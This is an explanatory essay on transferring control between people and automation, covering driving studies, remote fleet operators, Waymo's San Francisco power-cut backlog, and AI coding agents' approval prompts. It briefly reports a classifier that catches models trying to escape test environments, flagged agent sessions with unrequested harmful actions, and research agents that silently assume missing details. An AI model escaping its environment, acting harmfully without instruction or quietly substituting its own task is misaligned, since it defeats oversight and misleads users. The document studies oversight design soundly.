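Most comparisons favour gradual transfer on average. In a simulator experiment reported in *Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars*, drivers steered better and gave better ratings after gradual transfers than after an instant switch or overriding the automation themselves. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, also found that shared steering made take-overs safer overall for their 32 drivers. But when another vehicle braked suddenly, shared steering widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding.

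*Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019) compares two ways of returning steering control to a driver. Thirty drivers played Angry Birds on a touchscreen while a simulated car drove itself at 100 kilometres an hour. When a stationary car appeared in their lane, they had 5 or 7 seconds to take over and steer round it. In one condition, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver intervened. In the other, it reduced its steering force but continued to help with the lane change.

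With shared steering, drivers got onto a collision-free path earlier, had lower sideways acceleration and followed a more consistent path. They also passed closer to the stationary car. According to Van Dintel, this was probably because the machine always planned a four-second lane change. Drivers with a five-second time budget took about two seconds to react, which left only three, so the machine was still guiding them through the lane change as they passed the car. The driver and the motor pushed against each other more when time was short.

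Drivers hit the stationary car four times with instant release and once with shared steering, in 300 take-overs with each method. This difference is not evidence for shared steering, because the drivers who crashed had failed to react in time, and the two methods were identical until the driver reacted. A timing error gave drivers 5 seconds instead of 7 in 45 of the 150 less urgent trials with instant release. Van Dintel moved those trials to the urgent group, which left the comparison uneven. The conference version, *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* (Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2020), reports the same trade-off, a larger margin ahead but a smaller one at the side, and no significant difference in drivers' opinions of the two methods.

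*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares shared steering with a handover on request. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour past ten obstacles per run. The drivers knew that two of the obstacles were invisible to them and another two were invisible to the automation. In one condition, drivers pressed a button to take over the steering. In another, they and the automation steered the same wheel throughout. In a third, the driver steered, but the automation took control of the wheel if it predicted a collision.

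| Who could detect the obstacle | Hits with the button | Hits with shared steering | Hits when the machine could seize the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (198 obstacles) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the machine (66) | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Only the driver (66) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total (330) | 10 | 6 | 22 |

Drivers hit the fewest obstacles with shared steering, but the overall difference between the three conditions was not significant. When only the driver could see the obstacle, the case that calls for a handover, the button worked about as well as shared steering. Averaged over all the obstacles they avoided, drivers started to swerve about 0.9 metres earlier with shared steering, which is less than a tenth of a second at this speed.

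The top row shows a drawback of combining two controllers. Drivers alone and the automation alone hit none of the obstacles they could detect, yet together they hit nine that both could detect. The 19 hits in the last column may have a similar cause, if drivers resisted a swerve around something they could not see. The main advantage supporters expect from shared steering is that it keeps people alert over long journeys. The experiment could not test this because each run lasted about 90 seconds and the drivers were expecting faults.

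A gradual transfer can also leave drivers unsure how much control they have over the steering. In the experiment by Maggi and colleagues, drivers rated their own authority over the steering at about 5 out of 7 on average, and the rating did not differ significantly with how much the car helped. Half of the drivers wandered more in their lane after the car had requested the take-over, steered strongly for a while and then let go. The researchers recommend strong steering help only when the car starts the transfer, because drivers who start it themselves tend to resist the help.

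### Should drivers share the steering all the time?

If shared steering makes handovers smoother, a car could use it for the whole journey and hardly need handovers. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) write up a debate on this question that they had held in front of students for ten years.

David Abbink argues for haptic shared control. He attributes loss of awareness, fading skills and misplaced trust to the decision to trade control between driver and machine, rather than to automation itself. He thinks that as long as drivers are responsible for catching the automation's errors, they should keep their hands on the wheel, feel through it what the automation is doing, and be able to correct the automation without switching it off. He cites a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just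 before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation left the road.

De Winter replies that sharing control with a person still leaves room for human error. The gains in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 without it, and machines can keep to a lane better than people anyway. The drivers also went faster with shared steering, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106. Conflicts between driver and car are unavoidable, because the car can't always predict whether the driver wants to change lanes.

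De Winter's strongest argument is a calculation based on an experiment in which cars had to swerve to avoid a pedestrian. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, there would be about 10 collisions if the machine steered alone. With shared steering, there would be 55 if the machine pushed hard and 228 if it pushed gently. He adds that the machine alone would still do better if it were right only 75% of the time.

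This is a good argument for letting a machine take control *from* a driver in the last second before a crash. It applies much less to handing control *to* a driver, which a car mostly needs to do when it can't handle the situation. A calculation in which the machine handles 99% of situations gives those cases almost no weight. Abbink's evidence has the opposite problem because it concerns a complete failure just before a bend, which is about the worst case for a supervising driver and, as de Winter points out, a rare one.

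Bastiaan Petermeijer suggests that the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a motorway, a capable car can predict when it will reach its limits and give the driver plenty of time, so trading control works well. In a city, the available time is unpredictable, so drivers should share the steering or at least keep their hands near the wheel. In the most complex traffic, they have to drive manually. Petermeijer's curves for this are hypothetical, but the reasoning fits the research on time budgets. He also accepts that little evidence shows shared steering keeps drivers mentally engaged, and that their attention might drift even while they hold the wheel. The test-track drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel are a reason to take that risk seriously, although they were not using haptic shared control.

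The two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. Abbink agrees that trading control is best once manufacturers can take responsibility for what the car does, and shared steering is no use to someone who wants to read. His argument for shared steering also does not apply to a brief gradual handover. The drivers in Flemisch's experiment did well because they had been steering all along, whereas van Dintel's had been playing a game until a few seconds before the handover.

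### A recommendation before a request

A car can also negotiate over when the transfer happens. Saito, Ichinose and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of driver-initiated driver control during scheduled transitions*, tested a car that recommends a take-over and leaves the decision and the pace to the driver. This suits transfers that the car can plan for, such as one before a motorway exit. Thirty-nine drivers spent 21 minutes on a simulated motorway, and the researchers compared four kinds of message:

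- no information about the situation
- information about the situation
- the information, with encouragement to monitor the road
- the information, with the sentence "I recommend that you deactivate the automated driving mode"

With the recommendation, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road ahead for longer, and switched off the automation themselves. Those who took over in this way avoided obstacles more safely. The way they took over may not fully explain this, because drivers chose whether to follow the advice, and the more attentive ones may have been both more likely to follow it and better at avoiding obstacles.

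Some drivers did not take over despite the recommendation. Saito and colleagues see the next problem as designing steps that escalate until the driver decides to act. If the driver ignores the recommendation, the car needs to follow it with a take-over request, and then with a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver ignores that too. Adding a recommendation to an unprompted handover therefore has little downside. If the driver accepts, they take over early and at a moment they chose, and if they ignore it, the car can still make its request at the usual time. The main danger is that drivers learn to treat the recommendation as optional and then treat the request the same way.

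### When either side can switch

In a *mixed-initiative* system, both the person and the machine can switch control at any time, in either direction. This seems to combine the advantages of both routes, because the system does not depend on one side noticing a problem, but the two can disagree. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *conflict for control* for a cycle in which the operator and the robot keep overriding each other.

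A reasonable rule can cause such a conflict. In an earlier system, the robot compared its progress towards its goal with the progress predicted by a planning program, and switched control when progress was poor. If the operator takes the joystick to look at something off the route, the robot's progress drops, and the software registers this as bad driving and takes control back. The operator takes it again, and the cycle repeats.

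Panagopoulos and colleagues gave the robot two more kinds of information. A webcam showed whether the operator was facing the screen, and a program estimated where the operator was trying to go. The new rules kept the robot from handing control to someone who was looking away, and from taking it from someone who was exploring on purpose. Thirteen people used both systems to search a simulated disaster site, with puzzles to distract them.

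| Average per trial | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Switches by the robot | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Switches by the operator | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Time to finish | 283 seconds | 272 seconds |

Conflicts fell by half and collisions by more than half, while completion time and overall workload did not differ significantly. There were about 0.85 conflicts for every switch by the robot under both systems, so the robot seems to have caused fewer conflicts because it switched less often. The experiment shows that a better-informed robot works better with an operator. It had no condition in which only the operator could switch, so it does not show that operators are better off with a robot that can take control from them.

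Other researchers have tried to prevent these conflicts with rules for reaching agreement. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe one system in which either side can propose a switch but the other must consent, and another in which the person and the robot negotiate, conceding more as time passes. Requiring the person's consent makes sense when the machine proposes the handover and can keep operating while it waits. Requiring the machine's consent makes much less sense, because a person who needs it to take over no longer has an override.

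### Agreeing in advance when to return a task

People and machines can also agree on who controls what before the task begins. Miller and Parasuraman propose delegating through *plays*, which, as in team sports, are named plans whose main steps everyone knows. The person calls a play and adds as much detail as they like, and the machine works out the rest.

The details can include when to give the task back. A drone operator might call a play for watching a bridge and tell the drone to return control if a boat approaches or the battery falls below 30%. When a boat approaches, the drone starts the transfer, so the handover is unprompted. But the operator chose the condition, so a message stating that condition also explains why control is coming back. The operator also made the decision at a quiet moment, which avoids much of the extra work that Bailey's students had.

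Like any operating limit, an agreed condition covers only the situations somebody thought of. If a lorry stops on the bridge, the drone keeps circling unless a more general rule applies. The operator may also have forgotten a condition they set two hours ago, or may not be ready to take over when it is met. The agreement therefore needs to require notice before the handover and specify what the machine should do if nobody answers.

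### Which weaknesses go and which appear

| Design | What it improves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual transfer | Softens the jolt when the machine lets go | Opposing forces on the wheel, and doubt about who is steering |
| Recommendation | Lets the driver choose the moment without having to notice the need alone | A message that drivers can learn to ignore |
| Mixed initiative | Gives each side a chance to correct the other | Repeated struggles over control |
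| Plays | Moves the decision to a quieter time | Conditions that are incomplete or forgotten |

These designs work best for handovers that are not urgent. A recommendation or an agreed condition needs time to take effect, and a gradual transfer needs a machine that can still steer sensibly while it gives up control. If a sensor fails without warning, none of them helps much unless the driver was already sharing the steering.

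Gradual and negotiated handover can be combined when the handover is planned. Before a motorway exit, a car could recommend a take-over a minute or two ahead, request one if the driver does nothing, and fade out its steering only once it detects that the driver is steering. In an emergency override, the machine should yield at once, except in the rare cases that justify a refusal. When the driver brakes beside the drifting lorry, a car that fades out over five seconds or starts a negotiation is keeping control from someone who has already decided to take it.

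## When one person answers for many machines

A driver deals with one car, but someone in a remote operations centre may answer requests from dozens. In the earlier ask-or-act example, the drawbacks of asking were the interruption and the machine's wait. When several machines rely on one person, each request also delays every machine behind it in the queue.

### How many machines one person can serve

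Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. They calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time the person spends on the robot at each intervention.

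fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

If a vehicle runs by itself for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, fan-out is 60/2 = 30.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening the time a robot runs unattended (its neglect time) or by shortening interventions, but improving one can worsen the other enough to cancel the gain. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run for hours but take so long to instruct that one person can serve fewer robots. Neglect time alone can also mislead, because a robot that moves more slowly takes longer to reach its next obstacle.

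People usually manage fewer robots than the formula suggests. They have to remember what each robot was doing, so interaction effort grows with the number of robots. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010), Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues object that the model assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. If each vehicle in the example also raised one false alarm an hour that took two minutes to dismiss, fan-out would fall from 30 to 15.

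Much of the effort of an intervention is thinking, which is hard to time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how many robots a person keeps active and how long each stays active, then divide the time by the number of robots to estimate the effort. If each robot's full cycle lasts ten minutes and the person keeps five robots going, an intervention takes about two minutes of attention.

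### Why waits grow faster than requests

Fan-out leaves out waiting. Suppose one operator serves 20 vehicles, each of which asks for help once an hour, and a request takes two minutes on average. The operator is busy for 40 minutes in the hour, well within the fan-out of 30. But requests arrive at random, so some arrive while the operator is dealing with another. The standard formula from queueing theory is

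average wait = average handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

The operator is busy 2/3 of the time, so the average wait is 4 minutes. If requests rise by 40%, the operator is busy 14/15 of the time and the average wait becomes 28 minutes. The table also gives the waits for ten operators who share the requests from 200 such vehicles.

| Requests | Busy share | One operator, 20 vehicles | Ten operators, 200 vehicles |
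|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67% | 4 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 20% more | 80% | 8 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 40% more | 93% | 28 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 50% more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The same formula gives the delay one vehicle's request causes the others. At the normal rate with one operator, an extra request adds an average of 12 minutes to the other vehicles' combined waiting time. When requests are 40% more frequent, it adds seven hours. A machine whose rule for requesting help counts only its own wait will therefore ask too often, especially when the operator is already busy.

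These figures depend on the assumptions that the operator answers requests in order and never takes a break, that no vehicle withdraws its request, and that most requests are short while a few are very long. If every request took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long.

The calculation also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same overall rate however many vehicles are waiting. That is unrealistic for a fleet of 20, because a 28-minute wait would mean about 13 vehicles in the queue, and a waiting vehicle does not normally send another request. If waiting vehicles make no new requests, the average waits are only about 2.5 and 4.8 minutes. The 28-minute figure applies to an operator who receives the same number of requests from a much larger fleet.

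The most doubtful assumption is that requests from different vehicles arrive independently. If all 20 vehicles meet the same problem at once, the last one waits about 38 minutes, even if the total number of requests for the hour is normal. A large pool of operators does not prevent this, because ten operators take just as long to clear 200 simultaneous requests.

### Operators under load

The queue calculation treats the operator as equally fast and accurate at any workload. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2004) that suggests otherwise. Operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them as new targets appeared. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared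 every four minutes or every two. The operators gave only high-level instructions, so this limit applies even without manual steering.

That experiment varied the number of vehicles and the pace of events. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013) instead varied how often the automation prompted an operator to consider a new plan for a network of different uncrewed vehicles. Frequent replanning could raise workload enough to make the system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed new plans more often also increased their own workload, and their vehicles performed worse. A prompt to consider a better plan is less urgent than a request from a stopped car, so the experiment is better evidence about workload than about queues.

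### What Waymo's cars ask

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars can contact a remote agent when a situation is ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of unusually arranged traffic cones, where the car might ask which lane they close. The agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

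The car steers and brakes itself throughout, and can reject an agent's advice. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), agents answer requests in seconds on average, and cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent replies. Waymo has also built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

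By this account, the car asks for advice and never hands over control. Koopman (2026) disputes this in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a car that has called for help is not really in autonomous mode. A car that can proceed without an answer keeps both control and authority. But if it will not cross a junction until an agent confirms that it may, the agent has authority over that decision, even though the car does all of the driving.

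Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. If all the vehicles were in service, agents could keep up only if each vehicle needed an average of less than 84 seconds of attention an hour. That is plausible for questions that take seconds to answer. But Waymo keeps the number of requests confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how close its agents usually are to their limit. Agents also need certification for each type of request, so not all 70 can answer every question.

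### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

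The most detailed account is the one Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars detected the first dark signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or send them back to their depots.

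Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some reports, including one by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted the stops as more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, but some cars must have stopped more than once. The total also includes stops for ordinary traffic, and Waymo has not published how many were due to unanswered requests.

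The requests may not have been the only cause of delay. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Adding agents would not have helped a car that had no connection to them.

SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Dispatchers trying to get cars moved also had to queue. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

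Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since Waymo's cars had been detecting dark signals for about five hours before the requests surged. But the software also contributed by sending similar questions from many cars at once to a shared group of people.

### What Waymo changed

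Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for remote assistance. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that in a regional power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

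An early alert matters because a backlog outlasts the surge that caused it. In the one-operator example, suppose requests doubled to 40 an hour for 55 minutes, the time between the surge in San Francisco and the suspension of service. The operator can handle only 30 an hour, so about nine requests would be waiting at the end. Even if requests then fell back to 20 an hour, the operator would need another 55 minutes to clear the backlog.

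Removing the confirmation check is probably the most effective of these changes because the cars would no longer send the requests, but it also removes a safeguard. The thousands of successful crossings suggest that the cars seldom needed the check, though some of those crossings may have followed an agent's answer. There is no figure for how often an agent told a car not to proceed. The change also applies only to dark traffic lights, and the next surge in requests may have a different cause.

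Waymo also told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. Waymo's representative could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Missy Cummings, who ran the missile experiment, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

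Later events have not clearly tested the changes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there in November after flooded streets stopped several cars, which then blocked traffic. Heavy traffic and flooding are enough to explain these stoppages without a backlog of requests, but the stoppages show that one cause can still stop many cars at once.

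Other companies described further safeguards in their replies to Senator Markey. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless lorries, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of cars in service. As a last resort, Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which is a true handover of control. This can free a stuck car, but it takes an operator's full attention while other cars wait.

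### Why one person cannot watch every machine

Handover on request can work well with a few robots. The machines carry on until a person sees a reason to step in, which might avoid the queue. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed a robot heading into a dead end and stepped in before the robot detected a problem.

Watching takes time even when nothing is wrong. If one person looks at 43 cars in turn for five seconds each, a full round takes more than three and a half minutes. If a hazard is visible for eight seconds, the person has about a 6% chance of looking at that car during that time, and would still have to understand the scene and act. Waymo's agents instead wait for requests and do not monitor the cars.

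A veto has the same weakness when decisions come quickly. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the Patriot air-defence system, whose automatic mode gave operators about 15 seconds to veto a decision to fire. They judged this too short to identify false targets or tell friend from foe. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and investigators believed problems in the automatic mode were responsible.

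People near a machine can notice trouble that remote staff miss, but they need a quick way to act on it. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. Taking direct control of the car is faster. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). San Francisco officials object to relying on emergency crews to move cars, because it takes them away from the emergency.

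## AI agents that stop to ask and agents that are told to stop

An AI agent that waits for its user to answer a question usually delays only its own task, whereas a Waymo car that waits for an answer at a dark traffic light blocks traffic. Developers can therefore let an agent ask about far more things. The user can also interrupt the agent at almost any time by pressing a key or sending a message.

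An agent consists of an AI model and a program around it, often called a harness. The model writes a *tool call*, such as a command to delete a file. The harness runs the command and passes the result to the model, which writes the next call. The cycle continues until the model writes an answer or a question instead of a tool call, the harness blocks the next step, or the user interrupts.

### How a decision goes back to the user

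Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old files off a company server. If the user has not said how old a file must be, the model may ask and wait for an answer. Once the model has chosen the files, the harness may show the user the exact command and run it only if the user approves. If the server requires a password, the agent may ask the user to type it.

When an agent stops to ask for a preference, it keeps the task. When it asks for approval, the user decides whether one step goes ahead, but the agent still carries out that step. The user takes over the controls only to type a password.

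OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and it did not record what the user typed. This is traded control, as in a car, and it keeps those details from the model. Because the agent does not see what the user did, it has to look at the page again when it regains control. On some sensitive sites, such as email, Operator paused if the user stopped watching, much as some cars check where the driver is looking.

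Either the model or the product can stop an agent. The model normally decides whether to ask a clarifying question, so it can ask in situations that no designer foresaw. But a model that has misunderstood its task may not realise it needs to ask. A stop imposed by the product does not depend on the model's judgement. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, that checks for models trying to escape a test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Operating limits like this one can still miss actions that their designers did not foresee.

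### What Anthropic and OpenAI have built

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. Anthropic's decisions about Claude Code, its programming agent, have changed a good deal within a year.

Claude Code used to ask by default before it changed any file or ran any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Users could avoid the prompts in two ways, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where its commands can do little damage, but the sandbox took effort to maintain. Or they could turn off all permission checks, which was unsafe in most situations.

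In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews tool calls so that the user doesn't have to. It blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most new sessions on individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

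*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, describes the model as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the model can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If the user does not respond, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer on consequential ones.

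This is close to the transfer-of-control strategies that Scerri and colleagues devised after Friday cancelled its group's research meeting. Friday calculated when further waiting would do more harm than good, while Astra relies on the model's judgement of what is consequential. The design removes much of the delay that discourages asking, as long as the work done in the meantime doesn't depend on the answer. If it does, the agent may have to redo some of it when the user chooses the other option.

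OpenAI also has automatic checks that can stop a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, the task stops. Stopping is a sensible fallback where no user may be present, and it is about as close as an agent comes to a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs are mostly alike, since both let software review actions that people used to approve. Anthropic gives a numerical rule for when decisions return to the user, while OpenAI says more about what happens if the user is away. Only Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often its agent stops to ask and how often users stop it.

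### Who stops Claude Code, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses the use of Claude Code before auto mode existed. It divides sessions into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

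Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner checks each action in advance, so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users watch more closely. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and their turns may be longer. If a beginner interrupts 5% of turns, a user who interrupts at the same rate per minute but has turns twice as long would interrupt almost 10%.

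The study also counts how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification, and makes two comparisons that are easy to confuse:

- *Hard tasks against easy ones.* Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.
- *Questions against interruptions.* Claude asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions rose faster with complexity than their interruptions did.

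The first comparison suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain. The second compares how often Claude and its users stop the work, but does not measure whether Claude's questions were necessary. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments or may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it acts, may affect the numbers.

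Anthropic had Claude group 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping, and published the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
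| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, though it could usually have picked one itself. Few take-over requests from automated cars are optional in this way. Claude also stops when it lacks a password and cannot continue, like a car that has reached roadworks.

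Many interruptions also have nothing to do with an error, such as when people want to take the next step themselves. Some of the 32% who supplied context or corrections were giving information that Claude could have asked for. Claude's questions and people's interruptions can partly replace each other, so a low interruption rate could mean that Claude asks good questions or that nobody is checking its work.

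Some evidence from inside Anthropic supports the more optimistic interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But staff at an AI company are unusually good at supervising its product, and the model was also improving during this period.

Other companies' agents that use Claude through Anthropic's API get less supervision as their work becomes harder. Claude, which classified the agents' tool calls, detected some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A person can hardly approve every step when a task has a thousand of them rather than three.

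### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate. Whether users are careless depends on how often they approve the rare commands they should reject.

Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run.

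| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode missed. In the earlier ask-or-act example, a reviewer who approved every good action and blocked 13.6% of the bad ones would raise the value of acting from 2 to only about 2.5, before subtracting anything for the interruption.

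The testers also got worse with practice, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Similarly, Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people with other work to do missed more automation failures when the automation's reliability never varied. Pressing the same key at every approval prompt soon requires no thought, even though it looks like active involvement.

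The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so the figure may be higher than 13.6% for people protecting their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it had decided to replace the prompts. The article does not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the same test, which matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything.

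Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

People do better when the agent asks about a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about carrying the plan out. A plan is short, comes at a natural pause and concerns things the user knows about, such as what the program is for. It resembles the plays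 that Miller and Parasuraman proposed, where the person also does the thinking before the work begins. However, users may reject a plan only as a matter of taste, so the 39% figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

Many users had already turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. So the alternative to auto mode was often no review at all. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable only if such reviews are rare enough to hold users' attention.

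### Whether agents ask when a task is unclear

A model that chooses when to stop has to detect that information is missing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested this on three "deep research" agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. The team first collected real conversations in which junior researchers had rephrased a question after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version included information missing from the first, usually the scope of the question, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three standard tests.

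All three agents most often answered as if nothing were missing. When they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Removing the scope or a technical term made the reports substantially worse at answering the original question, but the citations were as accurate as before. A user would therefore see a well-supported report on a slightly different subject and might not realise anything had gone wrong.

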